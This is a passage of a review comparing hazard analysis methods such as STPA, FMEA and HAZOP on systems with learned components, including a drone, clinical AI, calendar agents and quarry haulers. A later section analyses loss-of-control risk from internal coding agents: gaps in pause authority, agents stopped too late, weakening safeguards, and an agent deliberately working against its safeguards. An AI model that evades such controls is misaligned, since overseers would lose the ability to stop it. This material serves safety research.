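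The students were also beginners. The five with some knowledge of safety analysis had studied fault trees or FMEA, so prior knowledge gave STPA no advantage. But an experienced FMEA analyst may have learned to look for software and timing problems that a student with two hours of training would overlook.

### Two analysts and a collision-avoidance system

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies both methods to a system much like the emergency braking example. This system also uses radar and motion sensors, and it warns the driver before braking. Sulaman had analysed it with STPA for an earlier study. Beer, who had 20 years of industrial experience, then applied FMEA without reviewing the STPA results. Neither analyst had a time limit, and the two analyses took roughly the same time.

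Sulaman found 22 hazards and Beer found 21. A diagram in the paper puts 13 in common, nine found only with STPA and eight found only with FMEA. The item-by-item matching gives a different result, because the 13 shared FMEA entries correspond to only 11 STPA entries. On that basis, STPA alone found 11 hazards. The percentages that Sulaman and colleagues report for each type of hazard also fit 11, and converting them back into counts gives:

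| Type of hazard | Found with both (11) | Only with STPA (11) | Only with FMEA (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software error | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction between components | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| System error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some hazards belong to more than one type. STPA's developers expect it to find more hazards in the interactions between components, and the pattern partly supports this, but the difference is only two hazards. They also expect older methods to miss software errors, but FMEA found many of them here. STPA gave more detailed causes, and FMEA provided a ranking.

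One of the hazards that only Beer found was a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. It had a risk priority number of 80 out of 125, tied for the highest in his worksheet. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complemented each other. That seems right, because a team that used only STPA would have missed one of the two top-ranked risks.

Neither analyst recorded any human errors. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but they also say that a driver who intervenes during automatic braking switches the system off for that situation. A driver who pressed the brake pedal too gently might therefore get less braking than if they had done nothing. An analyst should find this sort of hazard in a system that shares control with a driver.

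The study is also less informative about learned detectors than its choice of system suggests. The STPA analysis lists corrupted messages, delayed messages and malfunctioning sensors as causes of incorrect input from the object detector. It omits the case where the detector works as built but fails to recognise a person wheeling a bicycle. STPA allows for such a cause, so the omission shows how much the results depend on what the analyst knows about detectors.

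### An autonomous boat

Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, compared three methods that cover both attacks and accidents, using Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship. Revolt was not yet very autonomous. It could hold its position automatically, but people operated it remotely and it had no sensors for tracking other vessels.

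FMVEA extends FMEA by listing the ways someone could attack each component. STPA-Sec extends STPA by adding causes such as tampered feedback. In CHASSIS, analysts draw diagrams of how people use the system, then apply HAZOP's guide words to find how that use could go wrong, by accident or through malice.

The researchers found different kinds of hazard with each method. With FMVEA, they mostly found single failures, such as a lost communication link. With STPA, they found that someone could set a route from a dock that had not given permission because other ships were leaving. With CHASSIS, they found a hazardous sequence of operations in which an operator starts using the boat before completing the safety procedures, and delayed feedback makes the commands arrive too late.

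Torkildson and colleagues conclude that STPA and CHASSIS can find more hazards than FMVEA but can take longer. They report hours but no hazard counts. Drawing STPA's control structure took 30 hours, while the main FMVEA table took 27. They applied FMVEA first, so they knew more about the boat when they used the other two methods, which may explain some of the extra hazards.

They did find a practical problem with the version of STPA they used, which considers one command at a time. To avoid a collision, the boat may need to turn and slow down together, and either command could be unsafe without the other. They solved this by treating the speed command as part of the context when analysing the steering command. A driverless taxi that brakes and steers at once would need to be analysed in the same way.

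Torkildson and colleagues judge that none of the three methods would be sufficient for systems that learn. They expect STPA and CHASSIS to do better than FMVEA because analysts can study how a system behaves in operation regardless of how it was built, but they also call for continuous verification as the system learns. This opinion is reasonable but could not be tested on the boat, which had no learned component.

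### Whether people would use the method

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li, and Zio, 2021) applies the four methods to automatic emergency braking. FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variation in many functions can combine to cause harm without any failure. The paper assesses the methods with UTAUT, a model researchers use to predict whether people will adopt a new technology, and discusses how to combine all four.

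Acceptance matters because a company gains nothing from a method its engineers refuse to use. But engineers can like a method that misses hazards, or dislike one because it creates more work. Sulaman and colleagues also used an acceptance model, in which the two analysts, Sulaman and Beer, each rated the method he had applied. Both found the opening steps easy, but Sulaman rated STPA's search for causes as hard, while Beer rated the corresponding FMEA step as moderate. Since each analyst rated only one method, the difference could come from the analysts rather than the methods.

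Raters' experience also limits what their ratings can show. The practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* worked on machine learning and had no expertise in safety engineering. They had only brief exposure to FMEA and STPA, so their views were first impressions. Safety engineers might have the opposite difficulty, knowing the methods but not the trained model.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

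Recent researchers have mostly combined methods rather than tested them against each other. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. They used SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, to find technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to examine how users' actions could be unsafe. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or someone misunderstanding what the robot was doing, rather than a broken part.

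Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD and STPA for different tasks, so their results can't show which method is better. The methods also use very similar prompts. SHARD's guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value, and all but value correspond closely to STPA's types of unsafe control action. If analysts do find different hazards with the two methods, this may be because SHARD analysts follow the flow of information while STPA analysts follow commands and feedback.

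*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) merges HARA with STPA and maps each combination of driving context and unsafe control action to hazards, losses and measures of risk. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* adds a description of the vehicle's intended behaviour to STPA because the method gives no guidance on specifying scenarios. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes other hybrids, including one that uses STPA to derive requirements for learned perception and one that combines fault trees with event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an initial event. These proposals show that researchers see gaps in the individual methods, but merging two methods doesn't show how much each contributes.

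*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) does compare methods, and it includes SOTIF as a category. Experts marked which methods, with their extensions, apply to each source of hazards at a centre that controls ships from shore:

| Method | Data communication | Human-machine interface | Human operator | SOTIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
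| HAZOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FMEA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RBAT, a risk assessment method for autonomous ships | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "no" for FMEA is plausible, since a SOTIF hazard can arise without any component failing. But the experts did not assess how well each method covers a category, so a method that finds only one in a hundred SOTIF hazards could still get a "yes".

There is even less evidence for systems with a trained component. Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with plain STPA using their own ratings, and a comparison on a drone swarm mainly concerns interactions between agents. No published experiment appears to have had independent teams analyse the same learned controller using different methods.

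### Counting without a list of the true hazards

Measuring what an analyst missed requires a complete list of hazards, which nobody has for a real car or aircraft. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner therefore scored each method against all the hazards the students found, so a hazard that every group missed could not lower any score.

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and seeing what share of the next catch is already marked. In the collision-avoidance study, FMEA found 11 of STPA's 22 hazards, or half. It found 19 hazards overall, counting entries that match the same STPA hazard as one. If those 19 were half of all the hazards, the total would be about 38. The analysts found 30 between them, so both would have missed about eight. The true number is probably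 higher, because analysts using either method tend to find the same obvious hazards.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one hazard. Three of the hazards credited only to STPA involve unnecessary braking, caused by a false collision assessment, a false braking signal or a brake system malfunction. Three other entries describe engine torque that stays too high, each because a different signal is missing. FMEA matched one of these three entries.

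Under the definition of a hazard as a state of the system, the three braking entries are one hazard with three causes, and so are the three torque entries. Merging them changes the comparison:

| | As listed | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found only with STPA | 11 | 7 |
| Hazards found only with FMEA | 8 | 8 |
| Hazards found with both | 11 | 11 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 8 | 5 |

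If closely related entries are merged, STPA's lead disappears, even though the analysts' findings are the same. FMEA's list may contain similar repetitions, so this doesn't show that FMEA performed better, only that a difference of three hazards is too small to mean much. STPA analysts are especially likely to produce closely related entries because they apply each of the four types of unsafe control action to every command, while an FMEA analyst can lengthen the list by dividing the system into more components.

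The people who sort and match the entries can also affect the score, even when they try to be fair. Sulaman, who had done the STPA analysis, first matched the two lists, and Beer, who had done the FMEA, then added one match. Sulaman and colleagues also point out that many earlier comparisons favouring STPA came from people who had developed it. In one of these, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, the STPA analysts identified 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents. That result is useful for aviation, but the comparison would have been fairer if someone had also checked the official documents for requirements missing from the STPA analysis.

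Finding real design flaws is better evidence than producing a longer list, and it avoids some of the counting problems. Staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, learned STPA and used it to find flaws in instrumentation and control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. However, the STPA users were reviewing designs that others had already analysed, and a fresh team using FMEA might have found some of the same flaws.

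Engineers have trouble judging a hazard analysis even for simple systems. In the NRC's *Hazard Analysis for Nuclear Automation* (2022), a transcript of a conference panel, the moderator reports that international workshops in 2020 had identified this difficulty as a limitation in assuring the safety of digital systems. The panel discussed reactor shutdown systems, whose logic is much simpler than that of safety functions in cars or aircraft. Matt Gibson of the Electric Power Research Institute objected to judging newer methods against current practice, because nobody should assume that current practice is the best available. A list of hazards from an old FMEA would therefore be a poor standard for evaluating a newer method.

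### Differences between analysts

When each method has only one analyst, researchers can't separate the method's effect from the analyst's. Sulaman and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that two analysts who start with the same information will probably get different results. They consider this little or no threat to their own study because both analysts were experienced. But experienced analysts can notice different things, and one of the two, Beer, had spent years on systems such as railway interlocking.

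The analysts agreed on 11 of the 30 hazards in the combined list, or 37%. This figure doesn't show whether the choice of method affected the results, because nobody else applied either method to the system. If two analysts who both used STPA would agree on 80%, the lower figure would suggest that the method matters a great deal. If they would also agree on only about 37%, the study would give no reason to think that the method made any difference.

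Analysts' results may differ more when the system is learned. When Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, the lead author had to interpret the method at every step, deciding what counted as a loss, where the system ended, which parts were controllers and what made an action unsafe. She consulted experts, and her co-authors reviewed the results, but no second analyst repeated the analysis from the beginning. An analyst who treated data labellers as part of the system could find hazards that one who began with the finished model would miss, even though both used STPA.

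Torkildson and colleagues expect different analysts to produce more similar results with STPA or FMVEA than with CHASSIS, which relies more on expert judgement. This consistency would be useful to companies, but they did not test for it. Even close agreement would not show that the analyses were complete, because every team could overlook the same gap in the training data.

### An experiment with planted hazards

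*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* documents two large nuclear industry studies of human reliability analysis, which engineers use to predict how operators will perform. Researchers compared the predictions with what crews did during simulated accidents. They could test a learned system in a similar way by having analysts predict how it could cause harm, then running it to check the predictions.

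Researchers could build a simulated driverless taxi with a trained detector and plant 20 causes of hazards in it. They might omit people wheeling bicycles at night from the training pictures, train the backup monitor on the same pictures, and include an update that makes the detector worse at recognising children in bright sun. They would also include a few ordinary faults, such as a leaking brake line, to test whether the newer methods distract teams from routine problems. Before the experiment, they would check in the simulator that each planted cause can lead to a hazard.

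Teams of three or four experienced analysts would be randomly assigned to use FMEA with HAZOP, STPA, SACE, or no prescribed method. The group with no prescribed method is included because *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that STPA could inform risk assessments better than unstructured analysis, and none of the experiments described here tested an unstructured group. Every team would have the same amount of time, system documents and written operating domain.

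Someone outside the teams would rewrite all the findings in a common format. Judges who did not know which method each team had used would then compare the findings with the planted hazards. Entries describing the same hazard would score once. The judges would also count claims that turned out to be wrong in the simulator, since a team could otherwise do well by listing everything it could imagine. For each pair of teams, the researchers would divide the number of hazards both teams found by the number at least one of them found. They would then compare this figure between pairs that used the same method and pairs that used different methods, to see how much the method matters.

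The main obstacle is the number of teams required. Suppose teams using the same method typically differ from their average by 15 percentage points in the share of planted hazards they find. An experiment would then need about 17 teams per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two methods. Four conditions would require 68 teams and more than 200 analysts. About ten teams per method would be enough to detect a 20-point difference between just two methods, which a large company or a standards body could manage.

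Planted hazards are limited to those the researchers can think of, but a trained detector will also have weaknesses that nobody planned. After the teams hand in their results, the researchers could run the taxi through several million simulated encounters and look for dangerous behaviour that was not on their list. Any team that had predicted such behaviour would have found something the researchers had missed.

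## Applications to working systems with learned components

Engineers have applied hazard analysis to a jet drone flown by neural networks, to medical software, and to AI agents that edit calendars or write code. These systems have design constraints that classroom experiments lack, and several of the analyses exposed problems that engineers could fix. But the analysts usually applied one method once, so there is usually no second analysis of the same system to show what the first one missed. Teams that found nothing useful also had less reason to publish.

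### The XQ-58A flight tests

On 25 July 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory's machine-learning agents flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet aircraft, for the first time, on a three-hour sortie (*AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, 2023). Bowers and Thomas report how the test team applied STPA, a hazard analysis method, to the aircraft before the flight.

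The agents learned by reinforcement in a simulator. They receive the aircraft's state, its safety limits and information about other objects, and they command roll rate, throttle and normal acceleration (roughly, how hard the aircraft pulls up). The aircraft and the agents came from separate programmes, and the test team had three sets of protections against a bad command:

- On the aircraft, "command limiters" clip each command to a permitted range, and an auto-disable mechanism switches the agent off if speed or altitude goes out of bounds.
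- The agents' training taught them to stay within the limits, and an agent also disables itself if it exceeds them.
- The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time, and must do so if the aircraft exceeds any of the test's abort limits.

The team held three STPA sessions. The first took four days, including training in the method, and covered only the aircraft. The second took five days and added the AI. The third took two days and covered the AI in more detail. In all three, the analysts treated the network as a black box that could do anything.

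The first was that the command limiters check each command separately. Aircraft structures generally tolerate less acceleration while rolling than in a straight pull-up, so a roll rate and an acceleration that are each acceptable may be too much together. The limiters also don't check a command against earlier ones, so an agent could swing the aircraft left and right, harder each time, while every command stayed within its range. Bowers and Thomas recommended adding a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres.

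The second finding was that engineers could not easily change the auto-disable mechanism's speed and altitude bounds, so they could test it only by flying to the real limits. If the lowest permitted altitude were 3,000 feet, for example, an adjustable bound would let the team test the mechanism at 10,000 feet, with 7,000 feet to spare if it didn't work. With a fixed bound, they would discover the fault only when the aircraft was already at 3,000 feet.

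The third was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but it could be on when the agent was not in control. A pilot who wrongly assumed that the agent was flying might wait for it to correct a descent that nobody was controlling.

The analysts did not need to look inside the network to find any of these problems. The second and third could affect an aircraft with a conventional autopilot just as much. The first is more serious for a learned agent, because engineers can often prove that a hand-written control law will not produce growing oscillations.

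STPA had similar benefits for an aircraft with no learned component. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, analysed a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320 at 1:8.5 scale. They examined 33 control actions and found 73 ways these could be unsafe. They had assumed that a "Datalink Management Unit" was a controller until its designers explained that it was an ethernet switch. They valued what the team learned about the aircraft, but found the method slow and poor at identifying specific hardware or software failures. Much of STPA's value in flight testing may therefore come from having testers and designers diagram the system together, whether or not it contains a neural network.

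Bowers and Thomas called the XQ-58A's protections "effective but imperfect" and found that the aircraft's own mechanisms would not prevent all the likely problems. The design was already fixed, so the team had to cover some gaps with test procedures. Bowers and Thomas therefore recommended using STPA during design. They also recommended allowing at least five days for the analysis, and said that STPA need not be the only method.

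The Air Force Research Laboratory was more positive, quoting Colonel Tucker Hamilton as saying that the July mission "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". But three hours of flying without a dangerous event would show, at 95% confidence, only that the true rate of such events is no higher than one per hour. AFMC, the Air Force command responsible for research and testing, later reported a second flight, in which the agents flew the real aircraft against simulated opponents.

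Bowers and Thomas report no comparison between the STPA results and a full list of unexpected events from these flights. Such a comparison would have given readers some evidence of what the three sessions missed.

### A filter that checks the whole manoeuvre

A better limiter would check all the commands together, along with the aircraft's current motion. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed a design of this kind for the hypothetical Have Leash flight test. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter between the network and the controls would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the test range. A safety pilot on board the wingman could take over at any time.

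The filter chooses the command u that is closest to the network's desired command u_des and still satisfies every safety constraint:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖² subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every constraint i

Here x is the state of the aircraft, including positions and speeds. If the network's command satisfies all the constraints, the filter passes it on unchanged.

The constraints must account for the aircraft's physical limits. Suppose the wingman must stay at least 150 metres from the lead, is closing at 20 metres per second, and can reduce that speed by at most 2 metres per second every second. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 2) = 100 metres to stop closing, so the filter must intervene by the time the aircraft are 250 metres apart.

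Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA and found that the system should check the wingman's starting position and warn the pilot before activating the filter. If the wingman starts too close to the lead or to the edge of the range, there may be no command that can prevent a violation. The analysts also added several feedback signals and specified that the safety pilot should be flying whenever the team changes the boundaries of the test range.

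The hazard analysis also produced some "soft" constraints, such as staying out of the lead aircraft's jet wash and keeping the lead in view. Crossing the jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it could make the wingman lose control. Engineers would use these constraints to train the network, but the filter would not enforce them, so the safety pilot would have to watch for violations. An operational drone would have no pilot on board, so its designers would need to give this job to someone or something else.

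Although the controller was new, Hobbs and colleagues could reuse familiar hazards. They based the first three (coming too close to something, losing control and leaving the permitted airspace) on earlier analyses of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together. The fourth, manoeuvring too violently, came from work on automatic ground collision avoidance. The last two concerned lost data and incomplete missions.

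Most of the resulting requirements apply to the filter, the sensors and the pilots. Many end with an instruction to follow an appropriate contingency plan, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that writing these plans is a substantial task. They also do not specify how often the filter may miss a dangerous command or override a safe one. Since Have Leash was hypothetical, the study shows that STPA can generate requirements for such a design, but not that an aircraft meeting them would be safe.

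### Three systems with different human roles

Rismani and colleagues chose their three case studies partly for the different roles people play in them. One system warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, and a doctor makes the final decision. Another uses reinforcement learning to set a diabetic patient's insulin doses without a person approving each one. The third is an image generator that an artist uses as a tool, for example to make storyboards.

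The researchers had different amounts of information about each system. For the sepsis warning, they relied mainly on a published paper and one preliminary meeting with the developers. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generator, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15.

The researchers' guide, called PHASE, keeps STPA's steps but changes how analysts interpret them:

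| Step | Main change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and boundaries | Include poor performance and social harms, and draw boundaries around development and use | Loss of creativity or diversity from the image generator |
| Control structure | Allow a component's role to depend on the context | The sepsis warning advises doctors in one hospital and directs them in another |
| Unsafe control actions | Change little, but include bad design choices and poor coordination | Developers set the threshold of an image filter too loosely |
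| Loss scenarios | Add changes in what the model can do | Developers update a model without updating its safeguards |

The change to the control structure is especially useful. If a hospital requires doctors to act on every sepsis warning, the software gains control over treatment even though its code and error rate stay the same. An analyst who examined only the software would see no difference between this hospital and one where doctors can ignore the warnings.

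Developers can choose the training data and the type of model, but they can't directly choose what the model learns. The people Rismani and colleagues consulted also said they had limited insight into the models' learned representations. The researchers therefore based their system boundaries on what developers can control. They drew three boundaries for each system, around activities such as data collection, model development and use, and made a control diagram for each.

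One unsafe control action reported in the insulin case is that the pump fails to release enough insulin, which an ordinary FMEA would also list. It is harder to explain why the trained agent might choose the wrong dose for a patient unlike those in its training data. PHASE suggests recording changes in what a model has learned as changes in its process model, which gives the analyst a place to record the explanation but doesn't provide a way to find it.

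Rismani and colleagues argue that auditing the sepsis model alone would miss the danger of a doctor misunderstanding or over-trusting a warning. This is convincing, because such an audit would not include the doctor. But they did not try another method that includes users, such as HAZOP, so the case studies don't show that STPA is better at finding this problem.

They also acknowledge that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits poorly when people make decisions together. PHASE lets analysts include social factors but does not ensure that they do, so a less careful analyst could still leave them out. They suggest having several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists, which would help show what any one of them had missed.

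### Counting a learned policy's unsafe decisions

Some analysts leave the model out of the analysis. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) applied STPA to how doctors use AI diagnoses, and explicitly excluded poor data and algorithm failures. The hazards they found included doctors relying too heavily on the system, rejecting its advice too readily, and misunderstanding its explanations.

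Some of the resulting constraints are hard to test. One requires that the clinician not rely too heavily on the system, without defining how much is too much. Hagiwara and colleagues also propose comparing several methods of explaining the same diagnosis and treating disagreement between them as a warning sign. This could alert a clinician to an unreliable explanation, but the methods can agree on why a model gave an answer even when the answer is wrong.

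Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined the decisions of the learned policy itself. Their AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients in intensive care with sepsis. The team followed the principles of AMLAS, York's guidance on machine-learning components. Experts disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, so the researchers used clinical opinion and the literature to define four decisions that would usually be dangerous. They then checked how often doctors had made these decisions in recorded cases:

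| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Records with this condition | Share in which doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, but signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

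The original AI Clinician recommended significantly fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors had made in three of the four situations. In the third row of the table, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Across all 984,269 records, the totals were:

| Decision-maker | Unsafe decisions | Share of all records |
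|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

This case gives stronger evidence about a learned component than the other medical cases do, because the researchers measured whether changing the training reduced the hazards they had identified. Senczyszyn and colleagues proposed a similar change for their drone but did not report results from the retrained agent.

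The improvement was small. Retraining removed about 6% of the original policy's unsafe recommendations and left nearly 19,000. A short program could block all of them, because the definitions use only doses and measurements such as blood pressure, but blocking them might harm some patients. Festor and colleagues note that there are no clear thresholds for high or low blood pressure, and that some patients with brain injuries may need high blood pressure. Doctors may also have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The analysts are therefore unsure about the hazards as well as the policy.

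The totals come from the data the researchers used to train the policy, so they don't show how it would perform on new patients. The recommendations did not affect anyone's treatment, so the study could not measure whether they prevented harm. The four definitions cover only doses that are too high or too low, while STPA's types of unsafe control action also include timing errors, such as stopping a vasopressor too soon.

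### Language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent can send emails, change records or run code by calling software tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive rules for such an agent. The example agent resolves calendar conflicts, using tools to list events, change an event and send an email. Suppose a user books a medical appointment at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, giving the appointment as the reason. This discloses private information even though each tool worked correctly.

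The researchers listed the people affected, what each of them values, and what they could lose. The user could lose privacy, for example, and colleagues could miss a change to a meeting. From these losses the researchers derived two requirements, and then two specifications that a program can check:

| Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|
| Emails must not contain private information unless the user has authorised it | An email must exclude any data labelled as private to its recipient |
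| The agent must promptly tell everyone attending when it changes an event | One email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event |

A separate program would check each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. It could block the call, allow it, require a further call, or ask the user to confirm. The agent could not bypass the rules by misunderstanding an instruction, because the rules would not depend on its judgement.

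Doshi and colleagues used only part of STPA. They did not draw a control structure or go through the four types of unsafe control action. These steps might have revealed other problems, such as the agent telling everyone about a new meeting time after the calendar had rejected the change.

The rules were tested in Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that searches all possible sequences of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the tool quickly found sequences in which the agent leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. Because the search is exhaustive up to that length, this result is much stronger within the model than a series of successful trials.

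But the approach depends on correct labels. In a real calendar, someone or something has to mark the appointment as private. If a language model does this, its errors can let private data through again. The researchers propose that tools supply labels in a standard format, and they left building a working version of the checking program to future work.

The rules also don't cover every risk the researchers mention. For example, the agent could obey both specifications and still move an important meeting to make room for a trivial one. Preventing that requires judging which meeting matters more or asking the user to decide. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with narrow tasks because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that people can use for almost anything.

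*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* shows that considering a wider range of harms can produce a much longer list of hazards. The researchers analysed an app that uses a language model to recommend walking trails. With help from another language model, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50, still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas suggest. Some of the 50, such as the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring, are missing features rather than dangerous states.

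The app had few existing controls to examine with STPA, so the researchers designed new ones for three of the hazards, which were poor personalisation, inadequate monitoring, and users being unable to withdraw consent. They did not develop controls for another hazard, recommending trails in dangerous conditions, although this could get someone killed. This is not a serious fault, because the example was meant to illustrate the method, but it shows that a team can generate hundreds of hazards with little effort and still have to work out which ones matter.

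### Coding agents inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, from June 2026, applies three methods to coding agents that an AI developer uses internally. The researchers define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They used public documents from several developers to model a generic company, and asked what risks might remain with ordinary safeguards in place.

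The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a general description. The researchers used it to examine published safety policies and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the policies mention pausing or restricting a model but do not specify who has the authority to do it. They identify someone who can approve wider use of a model early, but no one who can reduce its use. A company may have assigned these responsibilities without publishing them, so the results show only what outsiders cannot verify.

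The researchers used STPA to examine the commands that pass between the safety staff, software engineers, agent and codebase. One unsafe control action is stopping an agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. This could happen if a warning arrives late or the company takes too long to approve a response. In either case, everyone involved might make the right decision and still fail to prevent the harm.

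The researchers used FRAM, the third method, to look at ordinary variation in people's work. They found, for example, that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code may look to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. They also described how safeguards could weaken gradually in normal use.

STECA and STPA needed little adaptation, but FRAM normally assumes that technology behaves much more consistently than people do, an assumption the researchers dropped for the agent. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best, so it would not suit an agent that deliberately worked against its safeguards.

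The researchers were surprised that they could build plausible models from public information, but they could not use it to establish whether the problems actually occur. FRAM analysts are supposed to observe how people work, and these researchers could only read descriptions of how the work should happen. They also declined to rank the hazards because they had no data on how often incidents occur or how serious they are. A developer with access to its own records could check whether the problems occur and rank the hazards.

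The researchers argue that the three methods complement each other, since each produced different findings. They rejected fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA without testing them because these methods seemed unsuited to harm from interactions and gradual change. That reasoning is sensible, but the study therefore cannot show whether a HAZOP team would have noticed the late stop command or the problem with code reviews.

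The researchers also used language models to suggest loss scenarios and patterns for FRAM, and they warn that this may have influenced which possibilities they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats such assistance as a safety problem. It applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis, and it includes the model, the programs that check its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include unrecorded calls to the model, results from different model versions, and a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors.

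Engineers can deal with these hazards by keeping better records and blocking unfinished reports. It is harder to guard against a model that omits an important hazard from a correctly formatted analysis. A format check will not detect the omission, and a human reviewer may overlook it. Developers could test for this by running the model on descriptions of systems with known hazards and counting how many of those hazards it finds.

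## Analyses of systems made of several autonomous agents

Most of the systems described so far contain a single autonomous machine or model, and SACE's designers restrict their guidance to that case. When several machines work together, safety researchers disagree about whether STPA is enough. STPA's developers treat safety as an emergent property of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas assume that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly. Bishop's thesis, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, which Leveson supervised, recommends STPA for finding emergent behaviour. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat argue that STPA suits "static monolithic systems" and gives analysts no means of dealing with emergent behaviour in a system of systems, a group of machines that can each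 work alone but combine to do a shared job.

Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. The word can refer to an interaction between parts that engineers deliberately connected, as when the Tupolev's crew applied engine power while its reversers stayed shut. It can also refer to collective behaviour that nobody designed, such as a traffic jam. An analyst can look for the first kind by following the arrows in a control diagram, but there may be no arrows between the drivers in a traffic jam, because they send each other no commands.

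### A hauler in two modes at once

Baumgart, who works for Volvo, bases his objection on a quarry where eight driverless, battery-powered haulers carried rock. A central server, called fleet control, gave each hauler its missions. People drove the excavator and the wheel loader, and an operator could take over any single hauler by remote control, for instance to remove it for repair.

Baumgart and Punnekkat applied STPA to this takeover and found 15 unsafe control actions. For example, the server might tell a hauler to switch to remote control when nobody has asked for it, and the hauler could then move with no controller connected. But they object that STPA analysts consider one control action at a time and so cannot find hazards that involve combinations of commands, cascading failures or changes of state.

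In *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat propose adding a simulation to STPA. They use Petri nets, diagrams in which markers move between circles that represent states. They drew separate nets for the hauler, the remote control and the server, joined them, and ran the combined net with different message delays. In one run, the simulation locked up with the hauler in autonomous and remote modes at once.

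A real hauler can't be in both modes, but the impossible result led the researchers to a realistic problem. An operator might hand a hauler back to the server by mistake and immediately ask for it again. The server may already have sent the hauler a command to drive itself, and would now send the opposite command. If the first command arrives last, the hauler will drive itself while the server and the operator both have it recorded as remotely controlled.

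This finding is useful, but it is weaker evidence against STPA than the researchers suggest. Their STPA table has a column for commands that come too early, too late or out of order. In that column, they considered only a late request from the operator and marked it as harmless, but the problem in the simulation was a request that came too early. The hauler's mode also belongs in the server's process model, and STPA analysts are supposed to ask what feedback keeps that model accurate. None of the messages the researchers describe reports the hauler's mode back to the server, and one of their remedies is to add feedback for critical messages. A more thorough STPA could therefore have led to the same scenario. The simulation's real advantage is working out which delays cause trouble, which is tedious to do by hand.

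It also has drawbacks. The researchers modelled only one hauler with two modes, and they acknowledge that the nets become very complex as machines are added. They found it hard to show that a combined net was correct.

### Hazards that appear only at the level of the site

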